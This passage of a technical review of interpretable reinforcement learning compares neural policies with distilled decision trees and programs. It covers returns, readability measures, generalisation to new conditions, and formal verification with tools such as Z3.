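Decomposition requires a reward with several meaningful parts. A chess program rewarded only for winning has a single component, which is the Q-value it already had. The display can also omit a penalty. In driving studies by Septon and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues, the agents lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars shown to participants covered only the rewards for speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants therefore couldn't see separately how much the danger of a crash affected a decision.

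Splitting value estimates by reward component is a good way to expose a bad trade-off. Suppose a car overtakes a lorry when there is oncoming traffic. If the crash component of that action's value is −7 and the speed component is +14, the agent's estimates included the danger, but the expected reward for speed outweighed it. The designer can then increase the crash penalty and retrain the agent.

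A fault in how the agent perceives the road is easier to miss. Suppose its network has learned to judge the distance to other cars by their shadows, and was trained and tested only in sunshine. The crash values would be accurate in every test, so the bars would not reveal the problem. On a cloudy day, the agent could predict almost no danger just before a collision. Someone who saw the other car might notice that the crash value was wrong, but the bars would not show that the missing shadow was the cause.

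In a milder example from Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who saw only reward bars predicted the wrong target. The researchers think these participants needed the saliency maps to see how strongly the tank's own health influenced its choice.

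## How much performance do readable policies lose?

Reward decomposition leaves the network in control, so in theory it should not reduce the return. A readable policy replaces the network, which can reduce the return. The loss is usually small or zero on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, even for tiny trees, but it can exceed half the return on some simulated walking robots, even for trees far too large to read.

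### From cart-pole to walking robots

Ringer and Tokic distilled ten trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The table gives the average return per episode and its spread.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
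| Lunar lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The last three tasks involve controlling robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The swimmer's tree lost no performance, while the half-cheetah's lost 44% and the walker's 54%. The mountain car tree never grew past 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, and Ringer and Tokic later cut the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing return.

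VIPER's half-cheetah tree from 2018 earned 4,014, only about 4% less than its teacher, but Bastani and colleagues let it grow to 4,879 leaves, nearly five times Ringer and Tokic's limit. Ringer and Tokic think their limit probably explains the losses on the harder robots, but they lacked the computing power to test larger trees. Comparing their results with VIPER's can't confirm this, because the studies differ in more than tree size. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree earned more than VIPER's, but its loss was measured against a much better teacher. The two studies also trained their teachers with different algorithms (PPO in 2018, SAC in 2026) and collected the trees' examples in different ways.

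Another result suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) introduced INTERPRETER, a distillation method whose trees can test either a single feature or the difference between two. They report that trees of up to 64 nodes matched their teachers on half-cheetah and swimmer but failed to control the walker and a one-legged hopper. Their half-cheetah teacher was a SAC network from the same software library as Ringer and Tokic's. But they ran each experiment only three to five times, and in their larger evaluation a year later, distilled policies for simulated robots performed worse than the networks on average.

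A tree can also match a network's return and still behave worse. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that kept an inverted pendulum balanced, a task much like cart-pole. The network varied its force smoothly, but each leaf of the tree gives one fixed force, so the tree switched rapidly between pushing in opposite directions. A reward that only counts the steps for which the pole stays up would be the same for both, though the switching could wear out a real motor.

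### Forty thousand distilled policies

The 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues covers many more policies. They distilled existing networks into about 35,000 policies for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. The policies were linear policies, trees with single-feature tests, oblique trees, or neural networks much smaller than the original networks. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes.

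Kohler and colleagues compared these policies by running time and program size, the two measures described earlier, after rewriting each one as plain Python. One linear policy for mountain car becomes three formulas, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The program takes the action with the highest total. At position −0.5, with the car moving right at 0.01, the totals are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes the car right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the totals are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the program pushes it left.

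Rewriting the policies in this way made a large difference. Without it, policies of the same class scored almost the same regardless of size.

No policy class was best on every task. Small networks tended to get the highest returns on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games. When Kohler and colleagues compared the trade-off between return and readability, a small network did best on lunar lander and a tree did best on Pong, by either measure of readability. Lunar lander policies could be made more readable up to a point without losing return. The least readable policies failed to solve Pong.

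No policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Pong, with 20 inputs, and half-cheetah, with 17, both had fairly readable solutions. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the readability of the best policies from facts about each task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for running time and 36% for program size. This result is partly true by construction, because a linear policy or a network needs more calculations when it has more inputs. Seaquest differs from Pong in other ways, including having 18 possible actions instead of 6. A tree of more than 128 nodes might have solved it.

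"Solving" a task is also easier than matching a good network's score. Kohler and colleagues set the half-cheetah threshold at 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network scored. They lowered the hopper threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the available networks reached only 2,200.

### What running time and program size miss

Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. Kohler and colleagues see this disagreement as support for the measures, because it matches Lipton's distinction between following one decision and reading the whole model. The ranking by running time also agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies tested classifiers, and Kohler and colleagues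 didn't run a user study on their own policies.

Running time also probably understates how much easier a tree is to follow than a linear policy. The linear mountain car policy needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons, while a tree three levels deep needs three comparisons. A computer takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, but most people could compare two numbers at a glance and would want a calculator for 30.830 × 0.01.

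Neither measure depends on what the features mean, so a test of the pole's angle adds as much to either one as a test of one pixel's brightness. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one. The measures are more useful for comparing two trees with the same features than for ranking a tree against a network.

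Policies can also contain loops whose number of iterations depends on the state. The written-out program then changes size from one step to the next, so the method would need more work before it could compare, for example, trees with Karel programs.

### Cutting a tree down after training

Pruning removes parts of a finished tree. The simplest approach cuts every branch at a fixed depth and gives each new leaf the most common action among its examples. Ringer and Tokic's method, DACP, runs the tree, counts how often the agent reaches each node, and removes a batch of the least visited nodes. It also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which doesn't change the policy.

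A rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash, so DACP runs the smaller tree and rejects the cut if the return falls too far. It then splits the batch in half and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs. The smallest return it accepts is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where R_prev is the return of the previous tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is a floor for the whole process. Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ, and it stops one lucky result from raising the standard for later trees. Suppose the original tree earned 236, with Δ set to 24 and Φ to 118. If the previous tree earned 200, the next must earn at least 176. If the previous tree earned 260 by luck, the next needs only 212.

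These are some of the trees DACP produced for the continuous version of lunar lander:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 120 | 154.6 ± 146.3 | 59% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 64% |

DACP pruned a tree with 120 leaves further, to 32, and the smaller tree earned more reward. Its reward also passed 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that overfitted the training examples.

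Chance could also explain part of the improvement. If the spreads are standard deviations and each average comes from 100 episodes, the 52-point gap is about three times its standard error. With ten episodes per average, the gap would be smaller than its standard error. The 32-leaf tree is also one of the best in a long series, and the best result in a series is usually partly due to luck. Removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 points. These results are a reason to test small trees even after medium-sized ones have done badly, but they don't establish that 32 leaves is the right size.

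### Why a tree can beat its teacher

In the standard version of lunar lander, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. The theory of distillation allows this because the student's shortfall is the sum of its losses V(s) − Q(s, a), and a loss is negative whenever the student's action is better than the teacher's. If the teacher's action is worth 9 points and the student's is worth 10, the loss is −1. Ringer and Tokic think their teacher may have overfitted, and that the simpler tree generalised better.

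*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) also found a large advantage for a decision tree over its neural-network teacher, on a simulated power grid. The agent prevents overloads by changing how lines and generators connect inside substations, and it has 219 possible actions. A tree with 100 leaves scored an average of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the neural network. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the neural network. Yet it matched the neural network's preferred action in only 78% of test states.

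Dmitruka and Freivalds propose three reasons:

- **Less randomness.** The network still chose its actions partly at random after training, while the tree always takes the most common action in its leaf. If a network picks the right action 90% of the time, it gets ten decisions in a row right only 35% of the time. A tree that copies the majority choice gets all ten right.
- **Better examples.** The training data contained only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, so the tree spent its leaves on situations that mattered.
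- **Suitable inputs.** Much of the useful information was in discrete facts about which equipment was connected where, and a tree can split on these easily.

The experiment doesn't separate these reasons. Running the network with its most probable action every time would show how much of the gain came from removing randomness. A random forest with 100 trees and 190,628 nodes earned 5,581, so the result didn't depend on one lucky tree. But Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the network as only partly trained, and longer training might reverse the result. The tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed.

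A decision tree trained to copy a weak network doesn't always outperform it. INTERPRETER's trees did badly when they copied networks whose training had failed on classic control tasks.

### Where the inputs come from

INTERPRETER's 64-node trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. But a separate program, OCAtari, read the positions of objects from the game's memory and gave them to the trees as numbers, so the trees did not work from the screen.

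This moves part of the difficulty out of the policy. A robot with a camera has no game memory to consult and would probably need a neural network to find objects in the image. A person could then read the tree but not the network that supplies its inputs. If that network misplaced an object, the tree could choose the wrong action even if every test in it worked as intended.

The choice of objects also limits what a policy can learn. Kohler and colleagues note that an agent can't learn to respond to low oxygen in Seaquest if its inputs leave out the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, an extractor may treat the walls as background, although the agent needs them to navigate the maze.

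Even with the right objects, trees that tested single positions performed far worse than the networks in these games. In Pong, the useful quantity is the paddle's height minus the ball's, which INTERPRETER can test directly. But Seaquest's 172 features form 14,706 possible pairs, and the method ran out of memory on the games with the most features. Kohler and colleagues solved this by dropping features that never change during play, which left 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest.

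They also failed to reproduce VIPER's advantage in size. On the original Atari Pong, trees with the same number of nodes did about equally well whether or not they were trained with VIPER's weighting. One possible reason is that their teacher had no Q-function, unlike the Atari teachers in the 2025 evaluation, where the weighted method did best.

### A heat pump with four inputs

Some practical controllers have few inputs, and all of them are easy to understand. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a controller for a heat pump in a simulated building. It uses the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable indoor temperature to choose one of five power levels. The reward at each step is

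R = −(discomfort + 100 × electricity cost).

Earlier methods for training soft trees give every branch the same depth. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead add one test at a time, each at the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the network's. If the network almost always chooses the same power level in mild weather, one leaf can cover those cases, leaving the remaining tests for harder ones.

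Van Puyvelde and colleagues trained trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests on two months of data and evaluated them on another 14 days. Among trees with enough tests, the uneven ones earned daily rewards closer to the network's than full trees of the same size did. This suggests that a small tree can be good enough for a task like this, though the evidence comes from one simulated building over two weeks. They assumed that fewer tests make a tree easier to understand but did not check this with users.

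### The proof that mazes need no trade-off

The maze result mentioned earlier is a proof that an optimal policy can be a shallow tree. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, which Rudin wrote with Yishay Mansour and Michal Moshkovitz, starts by extending the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adding two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles that are each either entirely open or entirely blocked, so an agent in an open rectangle can walk to any of its corners without hitting an obstacle.

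The proof then shows that some shortest route always passes from corner to corner. A standard algorithm can calculate the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then picks the corner with the shortest total route. Ten obstacles produce up to 21 lines in each direction, so finding the rectangle takes about ten tests, and choosing among four corners takes three more.

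In general, the depth of the tree is of order

log k + 2^d,

where k is the number of obstacles and d the number of dimensions. Even a shallow tree can be long to read in full: twenty-one lines in each direction make 484 rectangles, so the tree could have hundreds of leaves. The term 2^d is the number of corners of a box, which is 4 in a flat maze but 131,072 in 17 dimensions, the number of inputs in half-cheetah.

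The result also depends on knowing the whole map. The obstacles must be rectangles or boxes aligned with the axes, and every step must carry the same penalty. Each move must either work as intended or, with a fixed probability, leave the agent where it was. A walking robot meets none of these conditions. Even in a maze, some of the tree's tests are oblique. Mansour and colleagues say that nobody knows how much performance interpretability sacrifices in Go, chess or Atari, where a good readable policy may exist but not have been found.

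In the robot tasks also, a large loss after distillation doesn't prove that every compact policy would do badly. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks. A linear policy for half-cheetah, which has 17 inputs and 6 motors, needs only 102 weights.

### Larger teachers

Most of the networks in these experiments are small; the teacher network for the power grid, for example, had two layers of 256 neurons. Trees can become unreadable even for agents of modest size, as they did for Farooq and Iqbal's drones. With 50 inputs and a depth limit of 20, each drone's tree had about 4,200 tests.

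*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) uses a much larger teacher, a language model that supervises a system and chooses how it should recover from problems. A tree gradually takes over these decisions. Its rules start short, and the method adds a condition only when the model's answer contradicts a rule. Once the model has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, the tree can apply it without consulting the model, but unfamiliar cases still go to the model. The tree therefore copies the model on only one narrow task, and people can read the system's decisions only where the tree has taken over.

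## Do programmatic policies cope better with unfamiliar conditions?

The comparisons so far mostly tested policies in their training conditions. A program that earns slightly less reward than a neural network in those conditions could still be the better choice if it keeps working when conditions change. Several early papers on programmatic policies reported that programs had a large advantage over networks in unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) conditions. Later work attributes much of that advantage to how the researchers trained the networks.

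### The original claim

The best-known evidence comes from the racing simulator TORCS, where NDPS wrote short programs by imitating a neural driver. Verma and colleagues (2018) found that the networks were faster on the tracks where they had trained. The networks lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 0:54 and Aalborg in 1:49, while the programs took 1:01 and 2:38. The researchers then ran each policy, without further training, on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The programs finished all four new tracks and the networks crashed on all four, although on Ruudskogen the networks drove 3,232 metres on average before crashing, almost a full lap.

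Verma and colleagues credit the sketch, which limits the search to PID controllers and a few tests. They argue that this limit can act as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. A large network could learn a separate response to every bend in Aalborg, but a PID controller has only three coefficients and a target, which are too few parameters to do the same.

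The programs also steered more gently. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. In another test, the researchers blanked out the engine-speed and track-position readings with a probability of 50%. The programs depend on exactly these two sensors, yet on the same track the program covered 1,976 metres before it crashed, compared with 21 metres for the network.

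In the follow-up paper on PROPEL, Verma and colleagues ran a harder test, with 25 runs per method and every pairing of five tracks. They counted a new track as finished if at least half of the runs completed it. The programs finished 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, and the networks finished 2. However, most of the networks had already crashed on two of the five tracks when they trained there. Excluding those two as training tracks leaves 12 pairings, of which the programs finished 5 and the networks 2. Neither kind of policy finished Alpine-2, the hardest track, unless it had trained there.

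In the same paper, the programs' advantage on new tracks might come mostly from driving slowly rather than from being programs. The slow hand-written controller that PROPEL started from never crashed on any of the five tracks, although it had learned nothing from them. It took 244 to 403 seconds per lap. Learned programs trained on Aalborg took 228 seconds to lap E-Road, while those trained on E-Road itself took 119.

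### Teaching the networks to slow down

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this idea by changing the reward for the neural drivers. At each step, the car earns

r = β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|,

where V is its speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues used β = 0.5, which halves the reward for moving forward and leaves the two penalties unchanged.

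Every term is proportional to speed, so β determines how far the car can stray before driving faster lowers its reward. Suppose the car points straight along the track with d = 0.6, on a scale where the edge of the track is 1. The original reward is 0.4V, so speeding up increases it. The cautious reward is −0.1V, so slowing down increases it. On the centre line, driving faster increases the original reward until the car is turned 45° away from the track's direction. For the cautious reward, the limit is about 27°.

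The table gives average lap times. The percentages are the share of networks that finished each new track, counting only those that had learned their training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
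| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

On the easier training track, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap. Ten of these finished CG Track 2 and nine finished E-Road, so about a third of the original 30 could drive each new track. The networks were also slower than the program on all three tracks, even the one they trained on. A neural driver can therefore transfer to new tracks, but the program is still the better choice for these three.

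The Aalborg results are more favourable to networks. Only 4 of 15 networks learned the track, but all four then finished both new tracks, and on average they were faster than the program on all three. A network can therefore transfer without driving more slowly than a program, and may only need to drive more carefully than the original reward taught it to.

Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for networks trained with the original reward from the 2018 paper, which covered three models, rather than retraining the networks themselves. Other differences in training may therefore have contributed to the improvement. They also didn't repeat the test with blanked sensors, where the programs' advantage was largest.

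### Giving a network the program's inputs

The second claim that Rajabpour and colleagues revisited concerns the grid robot Karel. Trivedi and colleagues had trained policies on grids 8 or 12 cells wide and tested them on 100×100 grids. On the stair-climbing task, a LEAPS program still scored perfectly on the large grid, while a network that received the whole grid as input dropped from a perfect score to zero.

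But the program and the network had different inputs. A Karel program can only check whether the cells next to the robot are clear and whether its own cell has a marker. These checks give the same kinds of answers on a grid of any size, while a picture of a 100×100 grid is unlike any input the network was trained on.

Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same few inputs as the program, plus the network's own last action. The cells around the robot can look identical whether it is going up or down the stairs, and the last action lets the network tell the two apart. In a maze, these inputs are enough for a rule such as "keep the wall on your right", which works however large the maze is.

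Each cell of the table gives the average score on the small grid, then on the 100×100 grid.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Top-off | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
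| Four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the program in every comparison and generalized perfectly on four of the five tasks. All of the policies failed on the large grid in Harvester, where the robot has to pick up a marker from every cell.

Fewer inputs can't be the whole explanation. The recurrent network, which has a learned memory of earlier steps, also had only the robot's surroundings as input, and it did badly even on some of the small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues think such networks are harder to train than a plain network that receives its last action as an input. They also tuned their own network, trying up to 216 combinations of training settings, and on three of the tasks they trained it from every possible placement of the robot and the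 goal. They took the scores for the other two networks from Trivedi and colleagues' paper without retuning those networks.

LEAPS may not have found the best programs either. Carvalho and colleagues matched or beat it with hill climbing, so its low scores may reflect its search more than the Karel language. The results refute the claim that networks can't transfer in Karel, but they don't show that networks transfer better than the best available programs.

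### Parking: the winner depends on the measure

The third claim comes from Inala and colleagues' parking task. The gap between the parked cars is 12 to 13.5 units long during training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies and tested each policy from 100 starting positions in both settings.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
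| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Drop between the two | 10 points | 68 points |
| Policies that solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks have a slightly higher average success rate in the narrower gaps. That matters most to someone who has to use a single policy without testing it first, although a car that fails to get out four times in five would be unacceptable. More state machines than networks solved every test case, which is the more useful measure for a developer who can train many policies, test them all and keep the best.

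The size of the drop measures how well success in training predicts success in new conditions. The state machines do much better on this measure, but poor training results can also produce a good score, since a policy that never leaves the space has no drop.

It is better to compare only the policies that mastered the training gaps, which were two state machines and six networks. Both state machines also mastered the narrower gaps, but none of the networks did. This is the best sign in these experiments that a program can learn a rule that a network misses, but it rests on only two state machines. Also, if one in 15 networks could solve every test case, a sample of 15 would still include no such network about 36% of the time.

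The two kinds of policy were also trained differently. The original task only checked that the car stayed safe, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to design a reward for the networks, based mainly on the distance to the exit. The state machines learned from an optimiser's plans instead. Some of the difference in transfer could therefore come from the training methods.

### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues concluded from these three cases that the usual benchmarks are too easy for networks and so don't show what programs are good for. They proposed a maze with corridors two cells wide, where a robot can't rely on always having a wall beside it. To find a shortest route, the robot has to remember where it has been.

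After 21 rounds, FunSearch with the open language model Qwen 2.5-Coder produced a program that scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones. The only reward was one point for reaching the goal, so these scores mean the network reached it in about one trial in ten.

The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. It starts a list with the robot's cell, then repeatedly removes the first cell from the list and adds any open neighbours it hasn't already seen to the end. It therefore reaches cells one step away first, then cells two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one.

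Two cells that follow each other on this list can be at opposite ends of the maze. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes the agent can "jump around" between them. Their published program avoids these jumps by reading the full map of the walls and the position of the goal. The language model's prompt included instructions for obtaining both. The program searches the map in memory before the agent moves, then returns the whole list of moves. But in the task as Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, an agent can sense only the cells around it.

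So the test compares a planner that has a map with a controller that doesn't. In Karel, the same researchers had shown how misleading a comparison can be when the inputs differ, and the difference here is at least as large. To isolate the effect of the representation, they would have to give the network the map or limit the program to the robot's own sensors.

The program's result also comes from a single run, compared with 30 for the network. Breadth-first search appears in many textbooks and code libraries, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data instead of discovering it from the maze rewards. Being able to draw on known algorithms is a practical advantage of searching for programs with a language model, but it isn't evidence about what an agent can learn from experience. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) takes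 the approach further by letting a coding agent read the simulator's source code before it writes a policy. This is useful when such code exists, which isn't the case for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

The network's scores are weak evidence about transfer, because it never learned the small mazes. The sparse-maze test also used mazes that were both new and larger, and work on language models suggests that a fair test should separate these two changes. Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* that models trained to find shortest paths coped well with unseen maps but consistently failed when the routes became longer.

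### Three possible reasons for good transfer

When a program keeps working in new conditions, the reason might be its form, the inputs it uses, or a looser fit to the training reward. The experiments support these explanations to different degrees.

Much of the programs' advantage on new TORCS tracks comes from weaker optimisation, which left them slower. A driver that takes every bend on one track as fast as possible will crash on a track with a sharper bend. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also stop transferring if the search could find faster ones, but they didn't test this. Speed is probably not the only factor, though. PROPEL can also produce decision trees, which lapped at least as fast as the networks on two of the five tracks. Verma and colleagues still found that the trees transferred better than the networks overall, but not as well as the programs.

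The choice of inputs matters most in Karel, where a network given the whole grid failed and a small one given the program's inputs succeeded. It matters less in TORCS, where the cautious networks transferred with all 29 sensors. The designers of the Karel language chose its inputs in advance, and anyone can give the same ones to a network. In TORCS, inputs are harder to separate from the form of the policy. The search picked two of the 29 sensors, and a short program can't use many more, so ignoring distracting inputs is partly a benefit of writing the policy as a program.

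The evidence that the programmatic form itself affects how well policies cope with unfamiliar conditions is the weakest. To establish this, researchers would need programs and networks that have the same inputs and do equally well in training, but perform differently in new conditions. The policies that mastered the parking task come closest to providing this comparison.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the re-examination, asks whether a type of policy can represent a solution that works in the new conditions and whether the training method can find it, rather than whether programs or networks are better. In parking, a recurrent network could in principle represent the same rule as the state machine, so the obstacle was getting training to find that rule. The paper also concludes that networks can match or exceed programs on all three older benchmarks,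 but the 2025 parking results alone don't support a claim that strong.

Programs may have a different advantage when conditions change, because people or algorithms can adjust them with little effort. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and then altered the game in eight ways. All three unmodified controllers survived the full 20,000-step test when gravity was stronger, when gravity increased partway through, when air resistance was added, and when the gaps were narrower.

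When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept the program and refitted only its numerical constants. In three of five such cases, the controller then survived the full test again. Refitting didn't work when they reversed gravity, because the bird then needs a different rule. They compared their controllers with a neural policy only on the unaltered game, so a neural policy might also have coped with the changes, or adapted to them after a little more training.

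## What failures have been found by reading or formally checking a policy?

Testing a policy in new conditions reveals failures only in the conditions someone thought to try. When the policy is readable, people can also look for faults by reading it or by using formal verification, in which software either proves that the policy has a stated property in every state covered or produces a counterexample.

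### A fault that perfect test games missed

The clearest example comes from a 31-node tree that Bastani and colleagues checked on a toy version of Pong. The game has no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position.

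The researchers wanted to prove that the agent never loses. Since a game could go on forever, they set out to prove only that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. If this is always true, it applies again after each return, so the agent never loses. They assumed that the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to cross the screen twice.

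Both the game and the tree are simple enough to write as linear constraints. Between bounces, a ball at height 12 that falls by 1.5 per step will next be at height 10.5. A bounce reverses one component of the ball's velocity. Within any leaf of the tree, the paddle makes the same move. The walls, the paddle and the tree's tests therefore divide the states into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one.

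Bastani and colleagues wrote out these constraints for 40 consecutive steps and added the condition that the ball does not return to the top half. They gave these to Z3, a solver that either finds numbers that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist. Z3 found numbers that describe the start mentioned earlier, near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle may miss the ball.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, which isn't surprising if such starts are rare. If 1% of starting states led to a miss, a test of 50 random games would include none of them about 60% of the time. With exactly 16 leaves, the tree was also readable by Vos and Verwer's standard, but it was the solver that found the fault.

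The researchers used the counterexample to find two repairs. The first added a test at the top of the tree that catches the problem states and chooses a safer action, and the second lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that no counterexample remained after either change. Every check took less than 5 seconds. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so an equivalent repair is possible only where engineers control the equipment.

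According to a footnote in the paper, the neural policy that VIPER had copied did not fail from the starting state that Z3 found, so the fault may have been only in the tree. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network failed from other starting states. If the tree controls the paddle, finding the fault prevents a real failure. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the counterexample describes a failure that wouldn't happen, and any failures of the network remain unknown.

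### Full marks without stability

In the cart-pole example described earlier, a perfect return hid the instability of both the tree and the network. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by replacing the teacher with a controller from engineering that calculates its actions from a model of the physics and is stable near the upright position. The tree they extracted has one test and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force on the cart.

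The proof that this tree is stable uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A system with such a function has to settle at the goal. The main calculation took 3.9 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in which the position, the angle and both velocities are within 0.03 of zero. It relies only on the leaf that contains the upright position, so it is in effect a proof about one linear formula.

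This proof also uses an approximation of the cart's physics. A separate proof, for a tree that also moved the cart to the right, was more limited. It used a linear approximation and showed only that the pole stays up during the first 10 steps of a 200-step episode.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to many more steps. Its verifier starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. The tree's tests cut the box into pieces, and the policy takes the same action everywhere within a piece. The verifier moves each piece forward by one step, draws a new box around the result, and checks whether any part of the new box is outside the safe area.

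The boxes must contain every state the system can reach, but they can also contain states it can't. Suppose the pole always swings left when it leans right, and right when it leans left. A box around these states would also include states where it leans right and swings right. So if the verifier reports that a policy is safe, that is a proof, but it may also report that a safe policy is unsafe.

König and colleagues tested trees trained with SYMPOL that earned nearly the maximum return in cart-pole. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of these trees might still never drop the pole, since a proof can fail because of a false alarm or because the check runs out of memory. Still, the number of steps it could verify varied widely among trees with almost the same return.

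Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair as an open problem. König and colleagues used the counterexamples as training data. For cart-pole, they traced each counterexample back 10 steps, to a state from which the tree might still recover, and started half of the new training episodes from such states. This raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds of this training did as well as ten rounds of the same training without counterexamples.

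The results were better in mountain car, where the goal was to prove that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, training turned a tree that had failed the check into one that provably succeeds from every starting position.

### How much harder is a network to check?

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their decision tree for the original Atari Pong always wins, because they had no model of how the game works. Instead, they measured the tree's robustness, which is how far the state can change before the tree picks a different action.

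For a tree, this takes one small calculation per leaf. Suppose the ball's height is 52 and its speed is 9.5, and the nearest leaf with a different action requires a height of at most 50 and a speed above 10. The height would have to change by 2 and the speed by 0.5. The measure counts only the largest change, so the distance is 2.

The table compares the time needed per state for the 769-node tree and for a network with the same inputs. The researchers checked the same five states for both. Reluplex was a leading tool for verifying networks at the time.

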